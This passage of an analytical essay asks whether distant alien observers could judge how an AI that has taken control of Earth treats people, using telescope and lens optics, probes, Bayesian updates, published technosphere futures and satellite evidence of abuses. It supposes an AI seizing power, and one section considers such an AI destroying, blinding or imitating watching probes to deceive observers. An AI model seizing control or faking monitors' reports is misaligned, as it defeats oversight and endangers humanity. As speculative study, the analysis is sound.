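or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, treats this share as the price of sparing Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI could capture practically all the Sun's light and still let Earth have its share.

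The total heat would hardly differ whether the swarm captured Earth's share of sunlight or let it through, because the energy eventually leaves the solar system either way. Earth absorbs about 70% of its sunlight and radiates it as infrared, much as the swarm would. Only the 30% that Earth reflects would escape as visible light, so the total infrared would differ by about 1.4 parts in 10 billion.

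In principle, a six-metre telescope ten light-years away could collect enough photons to measure that difference in about five years, if there were no other noise. But the Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, seven million times that difference. The observer would also have no identical swarm without a gap for comparison.

A swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated equally in all directions would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. If sunlight still reached Earth too, the planet's average radiating temperature would rise from −18°C to about 45°C. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would also have to direct the swarm's heat away from Earth or reduce the sunlight.

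### Telling a lit Earth from a dark one

An observer would have to look for Earth's reflected light, and the result would depend on where the swarm was.

If the swarm were inside Earth's orbit but let sunlight reach Earth, Earth might be easier to see in visible light than it is now. The Sun currently appears about seven billion times brighter than Earth. If the swarm blocked 99% of the Sun's visible light but left a gap for Earth, Earth would stay as bright as before and the Sun would be only about 70 million times brighter. Without the gap, Earth would dim along with the Sun and the ratio would stay near seven billion. A telescope like the Habitable Worlds Observatory, located at a nearby star, could in principle distinguish the two cases. Earth would be harder to see in the mid-infrared than it is today, because at 10 micrometres a nearly full swarm at Mercury's distance would be roughly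 two billion times brighter than Earth, compared with about ten million times for the Sun now.

Observers close to the plane of Earth's orbit might get another clue. The Sun is much wider than Earth, so a gap that kept the whole Sun visible from Earth would also have to be much wider than Earth, about 860,000 kilometres across in a swarm at Mercury's distance. As the gap followed Earth around the Sun, it would sweep a beam of sunlight across a band covering about 2% of the sky. An observer within that band would see up to two-fifths of the Sun's disc reappear for about two days every year, unlike the irregular flickering Dyson expected from "chinks in the curtain". The AI could prevent this by placing more collectors beyond Earth to catch the light that misses Earth.

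If the swarm were outside Earth's orbit and had no gaps facing the observer, it would hide Earth. The observer would receive the same infrared whether Earth was living or lifeless, and would need a probe to tell. The swarm's temperature would help locate it, since a full swarm hotter than about 394 K would have to be inside Earth's orbit. An image might also help, since a swarm one au in radius around one of the nearest stars would span nearly an arcsecond, according to Wright's 2020 review.

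### Heat from machines and heat from people

A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so eight billion people give off about 800 billion watts. A full swarm would give off nearly 500 trillion times as much. The observer could not detect people's body heat against that, or notice if people stopped producing it.

The same swarm could therefore surround thriving people, confined people or a planet where everyone was dead and industry kept running. A growing swarm would rule out the history in which people are dead and Earth is left quiet, because something must be building it. A finished swarm would not rule that out, because abandoned collectors would still absorb sunlight and give off heat until collisions broke them up. All four histories are also possible without a swarm, since neither people nor an AI would have to build one.

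Reflected sunlight from Earth would be slightly better evidence, but an AI might leave the planet sunlit to preserve its wildlife after killing the people. A dark Earth would be more worrying. Heat from a swarm inside Earth's orbit could keep the planet from freezing, but plants outdoors would die. People could still survive on crops grown under lamps. If the crops turned 1% of the light into food, feeding everyone would take about 80 trillion watts of light. That is four times humanity's present power use, but less than a trillionth of what a full swarm would collect.

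## Imaging the surface or sending a probe

Heat and gases can show that something on Earth is using energy, but a picture detailed enough to show streets, fields and people might also show who was still living there. It would be much better evidence than a spectrum, though it might not show how those people were treated. Human telescopes are nowhere near sharp enough to take such a picture, so this section first covers what they could detect, then works out what any observer would need.

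### City lights and city heat

Street lamps produce most of the light on Earth's night side. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that a six-metre space telescope could detect them with 300 hours of observation from 0.036 light-years away, or about 2,300 au. Proxima Centauri is nearly 120 times as far away. They assume that brightly lit urban centres cover 0.05% of Earth's surface.

It also assumes the light comes from high-pressure sodium lamps, which are easier to identify because they shine at a few distinctive wavelengths that natural processes on a habitable planet would rarely produce. Many cities are replacing them with LEDs, which spread their light more evenly across the spectrum and would be harder to identify.

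In two of the ten futures in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, city lighting reaches about 260 and 800 times today's level, which the study tentatively assumes the Habitable Worlds Observatory could detect. In three others, people dim their lamps or point them downwards. Lighting might be slightly better evidence of people than a factory's exhaust, because machines can work in the dark. But it wouldn't show whether those people were free or confined, and an AI could also leave the lights on in an empty city.

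Cities are also warmer than the countryside around them. Sheikh and colleagues take Hong Kong as their example and use the highest published estimate of the difference, 10.5°C, although another survey found no more than 2.8°C. They calculate that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect this heat from about 30 au, roughly Neptune's distance from the Sun. Even that distance looks optimistic, because the calculation treats each pixel as perfectly sharp, while Webb's blur at this wavelength is about three pixels wide and would mix more of the surroundings into the measurement.

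The method works only if the telescope can separate the city from the rest of the planet. If Earth appears as a single point, the natural variation in its infrared brightness is 50 times larger than the variation that the extra heat from all its cities would cause.

### How wide the telescope has to be

To keep a detail of size *x* from blurring into its surroundings at a distance *d* and a wavelength λ, a telescope's mirror needs a width of about

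D = 1.22 × λ × d / x

Suppose the observer is ten light-years away (9.46 × 10¹⁶ metres), uses green light (5 × 10⁻⁷ metres) and wants to see a city ten kilometres across:

D = 1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷) × (9.46 × 10¹⁶) / 10⁴ = 5.8 × 10⁶ metres

That is 5,800 kilometres, nearly half the width of Earth, and the city would still be only one dot in the picture.

| Smallest detail from ten light-years | Width needed |
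|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's width | 45 km |
| A city, 10 km | 5,800 km |
| City blocks and farm fields, 50 m | 1.2 million km |
| A person, half a metre | 0.8 au |

The Habitable Worlds Observatory's six-metre mirror would blur together everything within about ten million kilometres, roughly 750 times the width of Earth.

Instead of one solid mirror, the observer could use smaller telescopes spread over nearly the same width and combine their light to see equally fine detail. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, surveyed the conventional ways to image an Earth-like planet 32.6 light-years away and found that none, as currently conceived, could produce even a ten-by-ten-pixel map within a human lifetime.

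An observer could make a rough map of Earth without resolving the planet. As Earth turns, dark and bright regions come into view, and the observer can reconstruct the map from the changes in brightness. *Surface Imaging of Proxima b and Other Exoplanets* (2017) simulated this for an Earth with enormous solar power stations above its clouds and for one with reflective covers over its cities, and the structures appeared in the recovered maps. An AI that covered much of a continent with solar panels might therefore be noticeable, but this method could not show individual towns.

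### How much light a person reflects

A wide enough array also has to collect enough light. Turyshev's survey gives the number of photons that would arrive from an Earth-like planet with its whole sunlit side facing the telescope, and scaling this down to one person takes a few steps:

- From 32.6 light-years, the planet sends 7.84 × 10⁻⁴ photons per second to each square metre, for each nanometre of the spectrum.
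- From ten light-years, the figure is 10.6 times higher, or 0.0083.
- Visible light covers about 300 nanometres, which gives 2.5 photons per second per square metre.
- A person with half a square metre in view takes up 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ of Earth's disc, and so sends about 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ photons per second to each square metre.
- To receive one photon per second from that person, the observer needs 1.0 × 10¹⁴ square metres of mirror.

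A round mirror of that area would be about 11,000 kilometres wide, almost as wide as Earth. The calculation assumes that skin and clothes reflect about as much light as the average patch of the planet. It also assumes a favourable viewing angle, because Earth shows its whole sunlit side only when it is behind the Sun.

With a solid mirror, getting a sharp enough image is much harder than collecting enough light. A mirror just wide enough to resolve an object receives roughly 50 million photons per second from it, whatever the object's size or distance, because smaller or more distant objects require a wider mirror, and the extra area makes up for their fainter light. A solid mirror 0.8 au wide would therefore collect plenty of light, but a few small mirrors scattered over the same distance would collect too little.

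### Clouds, movement and glare

At any moment, clouds cover about two-thirds of Earth, half the planet is in darkness, and many people are indoors. An observer using visible light would therefore miss most of the population most of the time.

People also move, and the observer could not predict and correct for where someone walks as it could for Earth's rotation. Suppose someone standing in a field is 20% brighter than the ground. Detecting the difference with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 takes about 625 photons, because 20% of 625 is 125 and the random noise is 25. At one photon per second, that takes ten minutes, but a person walking crosses half a metre in about 0.4 seconds. Collecting the photons in that time would require a mirror about 40 times wider, or some 450,000 kilometres across, which is more than the distance to the Moon.

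Schneider, Léger and colleagues (2009), in *The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterisation*, considered an easier target, a creature ten metres long moving at one centimetre per second on a planet of Alpha Centauri. They thought seeing it would be impossible for many centuries. They said one-metre detail would need telescopes 600,000 kilometres apart, but the formula above gives about 25 million kilometres, so the task is harder than they suggested.

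Even with the Sun blocked, the rest of Earth would be about 260 trillion times brighter than the person. A solid mirror wide enough to resolve people would send most of that light to other parts of the image. But if the observer split the 11,000-kilometre mirror into pieces one kilometre wide and spread them over 0.8 au, each piece would be too small to resolve Earth, so light from the whole planet would add noise to every measurement. With one photon per second from the person and 260 trillion from the rest of Earth, reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 would take about 200 million years.

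### Using a star as a lens

Gravity offers a way around the enormous mirror. A star bends light that passes close to it, so rays from a distant planet that skim past opposite sides of the star eventually meet. Astronomers call the Sun's version the solar gravitational lens. For rays that pass at distance *b* from the Sun's centre, the meeting point is at

z = b² / 2r

where *r* is 2.95 kilometres, a length set by the Sun's mass. Rays that graze the Sun's surface meet about 548 au away, and rays that pass farther out meet farther away. The focus is therefore a line that begins at 548 au and continues outwards.

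An observer would use its own star as the lens and put the telescope on the side facing away from Earth. If that star were like the Sun, the distances would be the same as for the Sun. A red dwarf with a fifth of the Sun's mass and radius would start to focus light at only about 110 au.

From the focal line, the telescope sees Earth's light as a thin ring around the star. At 548 au the ring appears to touch the star's disc. *A mission architecture to reach and operate at the focal region* (2022) explains that a one-metre telescope can separate the ring from the disc only from about 650 au, and proposals usually put the telescope between 650 and 1,200 au. The ring covers far more of the sky than the planet would without the lens, so the telescope receives more light. A formula in *Mission to the Gravitational Focus of the Sun* (Landis, 2016) gives an increase of about 230,000 times for Earth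 seen from ten light-years.

The lens also projects an image of Earth into space. If Earth is ten light-years away, the image at 650 au is about 13 kilometres wide, and each metre of it covers nearly a kilometre of ground. No camera is that large, so the telescope has to move through the image and measure the ring's brightness at thousands of positions. Each measurement depends most strongly on one spot on Earth but includes blurred light from the rest, which a computer has to remove.

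Turyshev (2026), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, simulated imaging a planet 98 light-years away with a one-metre telescope, using an Apollo 17 photograph of Earth as the planet. Measuring 128 × 128 positions for half an hour each would take 341 days and recover details about 200–230 kilometres across, enough to recognize continents.

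That result depends on accounting for rotation and clouds. Earth's rotation would smear features at the equator across more than eight pixels in a continuous half-hour exposure, so the telescope has to take exposures of about a minute and line them up afterwards. When Turyshev treated a rotating, cloudy planet as if nothing had changed during the scan, the smallest recoverable detail grew to 4,200 kilometres. Repeating the scan 16 times recovered the surface, but this would take one spacecraft 15 years, though sixteen spacecraft could do it in 341 days.

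*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* gives shorter times for a planet 32.6 light-years away, but these cover only collecting the light and leave out clouds and rotation. The last column follows from the formula behind those times, in which the time increases with the sixth power of the number of pixels across the picture and the fourth power of the distance.

| Pixels | Ground covered by one pixel | Time from 32.6 light-years | Time from ten light-years |
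|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 100 km | 3 days | Under an hour |
| 256 × 256 | 50 km | 6 months | 1–2 days |
| 512 × 512 | 25 km | 33 years | 3–4 months |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 12 km | More than a century | About 20 years |

From ten light-years, an observer might therefore map large cities within a couple of decades. The map would be an average over those years, so a city that emptied halfway through could look only fainter. Even with unlimited time, the lens could not resolve individual people, because its own blur would cover about 26 metres of ground at that distance.

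### Why each lens telescope serves one target

A telescope on the focal line has to move sideways to look at a different target. Landis calculates that shifting its aim by one degree would mean moving about 10 au, roughly the distance from Earth to Saturn. *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) therefore treats the choice of target as part of designing the mission, with one main target or a few along the same line.

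To keep Earth in view, the telescope would have to follow the planet's image around an ellipse some 300,000 kilometres across every year. Earth moves at 30 kilometres per second, so its image at the telescope moves at about 30 metres per second and would pass a stationary telescope in seven minutes. Landis gives 42 seconds, but his own figures work out to 417 seconds.

Landis also doubts that 650 au is far enough. The ring appears against the corona, the glowing gas around the Sun, and he argues that the glow would be tolerable only beyond about 2,200 au. Turyshev's simulation includes this glow. At 650 au, the telescope receives about 77,000 times as much light from the corona as from the planet, and he finds that the observer can subtract the corona's light if the remaining error is around one ten-millionth of its brightness. Nobody has shown that a real instrument can do this.

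Getting the telescope into position is also slow. Turyshev (2026), in *Propulsion Trades for a 2035–2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission*, calculates that a spacecraft would have to average 154 kilometres per second to reach 650 au in 20 years. The fastest spacecraft so far leave the solar system at 3–4 au a year and would take 160–220 years. A nuclear-powered electric engine might cut the main journey to 27–33 years. If an AI took over in year *T* and an observer ten light-years away launched such a telescope on seeing it happen, the telescope could start work in about *T* + 40 and finish a map of large cities around *T* + 60.

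### Mirrors millions of kilometres wide

An older civilization might build enormous telescopes. Osmanov (2023), in *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, imagines telescopes about 10 au apart that combine their light. He calculates that they could make out a ten-metre structure from 3,000 light-years away. He estimates that collecting a million photons from it in an hour would take a mirror about three million kilometres wide, more than twice the width of the Sun. He thinks only a civilization that uses all the power of its star could build one.

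Osmanov's figures roughly agree with the two limits above. For ten-metre detail at 3,000 light-years, the sharpness formula gives a width of 12 au, close to his 10 au. Scaling the photon count used for the person gives a mirror of about 3.5 million kilometres. His derivation omits a factor that would make the mirror 2.5 times wider, but it also understates the Sun's visible light about threefold, which makes the calculated mirror too wide.

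Glare is a bigger problem for his design. By itself, each mirror would blur together about five kilometres of ground, so the structure's light would arrive mixed with light from everything around it. After an hour the signal-to-noise ratio would be only 2 or 3, and reaching 5 would take about four hours. Two mirrors also measure only one spacing and direction at a time, so building a picture would require moving them or adding more.

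The telescopes would also have to combine their light. Osmanov suggests recording the light waves at each telescope and combining the recordings later. No existing device can record vibrations that fast, so he proposes using quantum computers based on artificial black holes.

If all this worked, nearby observers could see individual people. At ten light-years, one of these mirrors would receive about 90,000 photons per second from a person in the open, and the array could in principle take only a few seconds to pick out someone standing still. The laws of optics therefore don't prevent an observer from seeing people across interstellar space, but the instrument would have to be larger than a star.

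Such observers are unlikely to be nearby, even under Osmanov's more optimistic assumptions. He estimates that the Milky Way contains between 6 and 3,600 civilizations of this kind. The upper figure would put them about 1,300 light-years apart, so the nearest one would typically now see Earth as it was in the eighth century. Both figures rest on guesses about how often life develops technology and how long technological civilizations last.

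### Sending a probe past Earth

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* calls a flyby or probe the most conclusive way to find technology on a planet, and it may be the only way in two of the ten futures the paper considers. A camera near Earth would show large cities and farms at a resolution of about 50 metres.

The drawback of a probe is that, at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 100 years to cover ten light-years, and its report would take another ten to get back. The table's figures are for a probe launched as soon as the observer sees the takeover, and they leave out the time the probe needs to speed up.

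| Observer's distance | Takeover becomes visible | Probe reaches Earth | Report gets home | Earliest reply reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | *T* + 10 | *T* + 110 | *T* + 120 | *T* + 130 |
| 65 light-years | *T* + 65 | *T* + 715 | *T* + 780 | *T* + 845 |
| 100 light-years | *T* + 100 | *T* + 1,100 | *T* + 1,200 | *T* + 1,300 |

A probe that can't slow down would have very little time to observe Earth. A one-metre telescope can resolve 50-metre details from up to 82,000 kilometres away, but a probe moving at 30,000 kilometres per second would be within that range for less than six seconds. To resolve people, the same telescope would have to come within about 800 kilometres of them, and would be in range for a twentieth of a second. A small probe with a one-centimetre lens would have to pass within eight kilometres of them, deep inside the atmosphere.

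Sending the pictures home is also difficult. In a 2025 survey, Turyshev considers a probe at Proxima Centauri's distance that uses its four-metre sail to send back a one-watt laser beam. A 30-metre receiver would pick up a few bits per second, and he calculates that an hour's flyby would return only about 10,000 bits, which is very little for a picture. But the probe could store its pictures and keep transmitting after the flyby. At three bits per second, it could send about 12 megabytes in a year if it still had power and could keep its beam on target.

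Researchers disagree about whether the probe would survive the trip. Schneider and colleagues warned that at 0.3 times light speed, a 0.1-millimetre dust grain would hit with the energy of a 100-tonne object moving at 100 kilometres an hour. Crawford (2010), in *A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"*, replied that they had exaggerated the obstacles. Most proposed probes would travel at about a tenth of light speed, where the impact energy is one-ninth as great, and he thought designers could allow for dust.

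Schneider (2010), in *Reply to 'A Comment on "The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterization"'*, accepted the lower speed but rejected the conclusion. Crawford's figures implied collisions with about two large grains per square metre of spacecraft, and Schneider argued that even two severe collisions would be too many for such an expensive mission. An observer that could afford thousands of cheap probes might accept losing most of them.

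Crawford (2017), in *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes*, concluded that humans might launch very light probes with powerful Earth-based lasers, but that probes carrying serious instruments may have to wait until a civilization can use the energy and materials of its whole planetary system. The observers an AI has most reason to consider would probably have reached that stage.

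### Probes that may already be here

The long journey matters much less if the probe left before anyone had a reason to worry about AI. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that a civilization could station probes around promising stars to wait for signs of technology and then make contact. Such a probe could observe an AI takeover as it happened. Its report would reach a home world ten light-years away in *T* + 10, at the same time as the ordinary light from Earth but with far more detail. If the probe were programmed to act alone, it could respond immediately.

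A resident probe might follow radio and television programmes as well as take pictures. Broadcasts that are unreadable from another star would be about 60 million billion times stronger at the Moon than at ten light-years.

Probes have had enough time to reach Earth. Vidal and colleagues point out that a civilization travelling continuously at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. They also say that people have barely looked for probes, so they reject some writers' argument that the failure to find one shows that no other civilizations exist.

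*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) similarly concludes that an uncrewed alien probe would probably have gone unnoticed. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) rates the completeness of searches so far as "extremely low", although existing instruments could do many of the searches that nobody has tried.

Small probes are hard to find partly because radar echoes fade quickly with distance. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that Arecibo's radar could have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres wide from at most 0.145 au away. A sphere of that radius has about a ten-millionth of the volume of one reaching Neptune's orbit. Lunar orbiters have photographed parts of the Moon at half-metre resolution, but a small probe could be almost anywhere else.

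### Where a probe could hide from an AI

A probe would have to balance its view of Earth against the risk of discovery. With a one-metre telescope, it could see the following:

| Distance from Earth | Smallest visible detail |
|---|---|
| 800 km | Half a metre, about the size of a person |
| 384,000 km, the distance of the Moon | 230 metres |
| 0.145 au | 13 km |
| 30 au, Neptune's distance from the Sun | 2,700 km |

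To see a person from the Moon's distance, a probe would need a mirror about 470 metres wide, which would be harder to hide. A probe near Neptune could stay small, but its images would show little more than continents.

Humans probably haven't searched most of the places where a probe could be, but an AI with factories across the solar system could search much more thoroughly. It could fill the space around Earth with telescopes and radars and look for a working probe's waste heat. Mining asteroids would also bring its machines close to many possible hiding places. A dormant probe buried in a distant comet might go undetected for a very long time, but it would not be observing Earth while dormant.

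Once the AI found a working probe, it could destroy the probe, block its view or study it well enough to imitate its reports. If an observer ten light-years away became suspicious and sent a test question, it would wait 20 years for an answer and have no direct way to know whether the answer came from the probe or the AI.

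## Inferring how people are treated

Even an observer with perfect measurements would have to work out what they meant for the people on Earth. Sheikh and colleagues tried this with present-day Earth and found opposite explanations for other traces besides rising pollution. An observer might decide that humans can't sense radio waves, because the constant noise would be unbearable if they could, or that humans use radio so much because they can sense it. A rapid increase in satellites could reflect short-term thinking or a grand plan.

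Some of the guesses were safer, such as the correct inference from city lights that people see visible light and want it at night. Sheikh and colleagues also think that a network of lit cities could hint at particular kinds of hierarchy, though a map of cities doesn't show who is in charge. They don't try to predict how aliens would judge any of this morally, but an observer would have to make that judgement to decide whether an AI deserved a reward.

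### How far a trace should change the observer's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. To calculate it, the observer divides the probability of the observation under the first explanation by its probability under the second. The observer then updates its opinion with

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose there are only two possibilities, that people are thriving or that they are dead while machines keep industry running, and the observer thinks them equally likely. It then detects gases from farming. If the chance of detecting those gases is 60% when people are thriving and 10% when they are dead, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds that people are thriving, which started at 1 to 1, become 6 to 1, so the observer should be about 86% confident that they are.

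Now suppose the observer wants to know whether people are thriving or confined. Both groups eat, so the chance of finding farming gases might be 60% in either case. The ratio is then 1, and finding the gases doesn't help the observer tell which is true, however good its telescope.

The percentages in this example are made up, and a real observer would have trouble finding better ones. It could count outcomes if it had watched many AI-controlled planets. Otherwise it would have to imagine the ways a planet's history might go and work out what each would look like from a distance. Researchers have done a version of this for Earth.

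### Ten futures for Earth

The first paper in the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series, by Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu, describes ten possible states of human civilization 1,000 years from now. The researchers began with three features of society:

- Resources are either scarce or plentiful.
- Power belongs to one ruler, a few, everyone or nobody.
- Society is either hierarchical or distributed, meaning that people mostly deal with each other as equals.

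These give 16 combinations. The researchers scored every pair of features for consistency and threw out the pairs that clashed, such as a single ruler and a distributed society. Only three combinations remained. Two have scarce resources and a hierarchy, one with a single ruler and the other with a few rulers. In the third, power belongs to everyone, resources are plentiful and society is distributed.

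They did the same for technology, using five features that included its overlap with the living world and whether anyone had planned its development. This cut 360 combinations to 11, which they grouped into six types. Matching these types with the three kinds of society left ten futures. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted descriptions and arguments, but the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the decisions.

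For each future, they then asked how people would get food and protection, how much land this would take, and what pollution, lighting and machinery would result. The table gives pollution as a multiple of today's level. The last column comes from a later paper in the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series, which considered what planned or proposed instruments might reveal, mostly from 32.6 light-years away. A probe that flew past could find technology in all ten futures.

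| Future | Who rules | Life on Earth | What Earth gives off | What might reveal technology, besides a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | One | An autocrat rations scarce resources and monitors a largely urban planet | Industrial pollution ×79, no farming gases, very bright cities, a radio beacon | HWO, radio, LIFE, gravitational lens |
| Wild West | A few | People compete for dwindling resources and the wealth gap grows | Industrial pollution ×21, farming pollution ×15 | HWO, LIFE |
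| Golden Age | Everyone | Vital resources are plentiful | Industrial pollution ×3.4, farming pollution ×1.2 | HWO, LIFE |
| Living with the Land | A few | People live by subsistence with simple tools | Industrial pollution ×0.04, farming pollution ×0.3 | Perhaps HWO |
| Transhumanism | Everyone | People have abundance and experiment with merging biology and technology | Clean air, very bright cities, a radio beacon | HWO, radio, gravitational lens |
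| Sword of Damocles | A few | Masses of workers maintain a fragile, engineered planet | Industrial pollution ×210, no farming gases | HWO, LIFE, gravitational lens |
| Restoration | Everyone | Communities repair nature after a collapse | Industrial and farming pollution both about ×0.5 | Perhaps HWO |
| Ouroboros | A few | Oligarchs have private bunkers while civilization keeps collapsing | Industrial pollution ×7.8, farming pollution ×3 | HWO, LIFE |
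| Deus Ex Machina | Everyone | An AI civilization has moved into space and left people with plenty | Clean air, no visible city lights | Gravitational lens, by imaging Mars and Venus |
| Out of Eden | Everyone | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | Clean air, no visible city lights | Gravitational lens, by imaging Mars |

The results for the Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO) look optimistic. According to the later paper's abstract, HWO could detect carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide from industry in up to eight futures, but the paper's text lists seven. Two of those seven, Living with the Land and Restoration, have less nitrogen dioxide than Earth has now, and even today's amount may be too little for HWO to detect.

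### Opposite societies with similar traces

Several of the most noticeable traces occur in futures with very different politics. Only Big Brother, an autocracy, and Transhumanism, where rule is shared, broadcast radio beacons to the stars. They also have by far the brightest cities. An observer could tell them apart by their air, which contains 1.1% carbon dioxide in Big Brother and the pre-industrial level in Transhumanism. But carbon dioxide doesn't reliably show how people are governed, because either kind of society could clean or pollute its air.

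Transhumanism, Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden all have the same atmospheric spectrum as Earth before farming, because people in these futures have cleaned up the air or moved their industry off the planet. HWO might still detect Transhumanism's city lights, but the other two would look like living worlds without technology. The same spectrum could also come from a planet whose people had died out long ago, once most of their pollution had gone.

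Everyone shares power in all three of these futures, but that isn't good evidence that clean air is a sign of freedom. Three of the five futures with shared rule have pre-farming air, and none of the other five do. The same pattern among real planets would be strong evidence, but the researchers chose the futures to cover a wide range of possibilities and warn against inferring probabilities from how often a feature appears. The pattern also depends on their judgement about which societies and technologies go together. They matched the two kinds of technology that mostly leave Earth alone only with shared rule. Someone who thought a dictator could move industry into space would have built a different set of futures.

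Observers could also misread a lack of visible technology if they looked while civilization was recovering from a collapse. An April 2026 paper in the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* series simulated each future scenario 200 times to estimate how often civilization would collapse and recover. In the Living with the Land scenario, technology was active only 38% of the time.

The timing of collapses would not reveal much about politics either. Big Brother averaged nearly ten collapses in 1,000 years, while Restoration, where everyone shares power, averaged about 7.5. The researchers chose the numbers linking government to collapse and recovery by reasoning about each story, and they say the numbers are not based on observation.

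### No AI rulers and no extinction

None of the ten futures has an AI that rules over people or confines them. The closest is Deus Ex Machina, in which sentient AI transforms Mars and Venus, builds structures across the solar system and leaves Earth to humans, who are well off. An AI catastrophe comes before Ouroboros, but human oligarchs take power afterwards.

It also has no match for the two histories in which people are dead. The researchers assumed that humans had not gone extinct, and left what they call "graveyard technosignatures" for a later study. Their reason was practical, since they infer a society's technology from what its people need. They estimate pollution from population and land use, and energy use at 75 billion joules per person per year. An observer could not use either rule to work out what to expect from machines that had no people to serve.

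The method also shows that much of human welfare need not leave a physical trace. It lists nine needs, including affection, participation and freedom, but the researchers only have to describe how each planet meets or fails to meet two of them, subsistence and protection. They add the others where necessary, especially where something physical satisfies them. A telescope might see a farm or a sea wall because it takes up space, but people could gain or lose the right to choose their work without any change to the buildings around them.

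Even the one helpful AI might be hard to notice. According to the first paper, the AI's structures around the Sun capture a large fraction of the Sun's energy, but the paper's energy table lists only about 10²⁵ joules a year, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The waste heat from that would be far too faint for the searches described earlier to detect.

### Signs that people are still alive

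The traces most closely tied to living people come from things that human bodies need and machines do not. Food is the most important of these, so gases from farming are evidence that people are alive.

The absence of farming gases would be much weaker evidence that people had died. In Big Brother and Sword of Damocles, people get all their food from urban factories and farming gases are at or below natural levels, yet about 30 billion people are alive across the solar system in the first and 200 billion in the second. Machines could also keep farming after people were gone, perhaps because they had never been instructed to stop.

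Artificial light is another such trace, since machines can work in the dark, but people may want darkness too. In Restoration, four billion people produce about 1/2,500 of today's artificial light, partly because they use most of it at dusk and dawn to keep the night sky visible. In Sword of Damocles, a far larger population gives off less light than Earth does now because it stops light from escaping upwards.

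Changes in lighting might be better evidence than its brightness. Sword of Damocles describes people letting holiday lights on the Moon shine freely for a quarter of the year. A factory would have little need for such lights. If an observer saw lighting follow a calendar unrelated to sunlight or production, it would have some reason to think that people were there, although an automatic timer could produce the same pattern.

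The observer could learn more from unbreathable air than from breathable air, but could still be misled. In the Sword of Damocles future, carbon dioxide reaches 3% of the air, a concentration that US guidelines allow workers to breathe for only 15 minutes at a time. Big Brother's 1.1% is about twice the limit for a full working day. People in these futures would need to spend most of their time in filtered air or have altered bodies. Altered bodies are possible in Sword of Damocles, where nanoscale engineering regulates most biological processes. An observer who knew only how present-day humans breathe might conclude that hardly anyone could be alive.

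### What satellites have revealed about abuses on Earth

Investigators already use satellite images to try to judge how governments treat people. They have large advantages over an alien observer, because their satellites are only hundreds of kilometres up, they know what a prison looks like, and they can compare the images with documents and witness accounts. If images alone leave important questions open for these investigators, they would leave more open for an observer at another star.

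Even coarse satellite images recorded the effects of war in Syria. Xi Li and Deren Li of Wuhan University used a weather satellite whose images blur together areas about 2.7 kilometres across. They found in 2014 that Syria had lost about 74% of its night-time light since the uprising began in March 2011. Provinces that lost more light tended to have more people who had fled their homes, and the relationship accounted for about half of the variation between provinces.

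Night lights are limited evidence of how people are treated. A district can go dark because people have fled, because a shell has hit a power line or because there is no fuel. The government held most of Damascus, which kept much more of its light than most of Syria did. That brightness showed that the city still had electricity, but not whether the government was arresting people there. Investigators learned about torture in government prisons from survivors and from photographs that a military photographer smuggled out.

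Sharper images have revealed much more in Xinjiang, north-western China, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Commercial satellites can show details about half a metre across or smaller, enough to pick out perimeter walls, watchtowers and fenced yards. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified more than 380 suspected detention sites that the authorities had built or greatly expanded since 2017.

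The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres. Watchtowers and internal fences are much more likely at a prison than at an ordinary college, so the images were strong evidence against that account. But they could not show why people were there or what happened indoors. Former detainees described indoctrination and abuse, and a leaked official manual from 2017 instructed staff to prevent escapes, lock dormitory doors and keep people under constant video surveillance. When fences came down at some sites, the images could not show whether the authorities had released the detainees or moved them to factories or formal prisons.

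North Korea's political prison camps are harder to recognize because some look like ordinary countryside. Camp 16 covers about 560 square kilometres and includes villages, fields and forest. In 2014 a United Nations commission estimated that four large camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. Former prisoners and guards told the commission about starvation, forced labour and executions, while satellite images confirmed that the camps were still operating.

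Camp 22, a North Korean prison camp, once held as many as 30,000 prisoners, according to some estimates. After reports in 2012 that it had closed, the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea examined satellite images and found signs that farming and mining were continuing. The images could not show whether the prisoners had moved elsewhere or died, so an observer who took working farms as proof that the same people were still alive could have been badly wrong.

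An alien observer would see far less than any of these investigators. From ten light-years away, the most detailed gravitational-lens map considered earlier would take about 20 years to make and would show Camp 16 as roughly four pixels. The watchtowers would be too small to see, and the observer would have no testimony from former prisoners to help interpret the image.

### A judgement from 32.6 light-years

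Suppose an AI takes control of Earth in year *T*. An observer 32.6 light-years away studies Earth in about *T* + 83, when the arriving light shows the AI's fiftieth year in power. Planned instruments would struggle to measure today's traces from that distance, so give the observer larger versions that produce clear results. It finds the following:

- Radio beams are still sending commands to spacecraft.
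- Farming gases are close to today's levels.
- Nitrogen dioxide has fallen to its natural level.
- The air is breathable.

The next table gives the chance of each result under the four histories. All these probabilities are illustrative guesses.

| Result | People thrive | People are alive but confined | People are dead and industry runs on | People are dead and Earth is left quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
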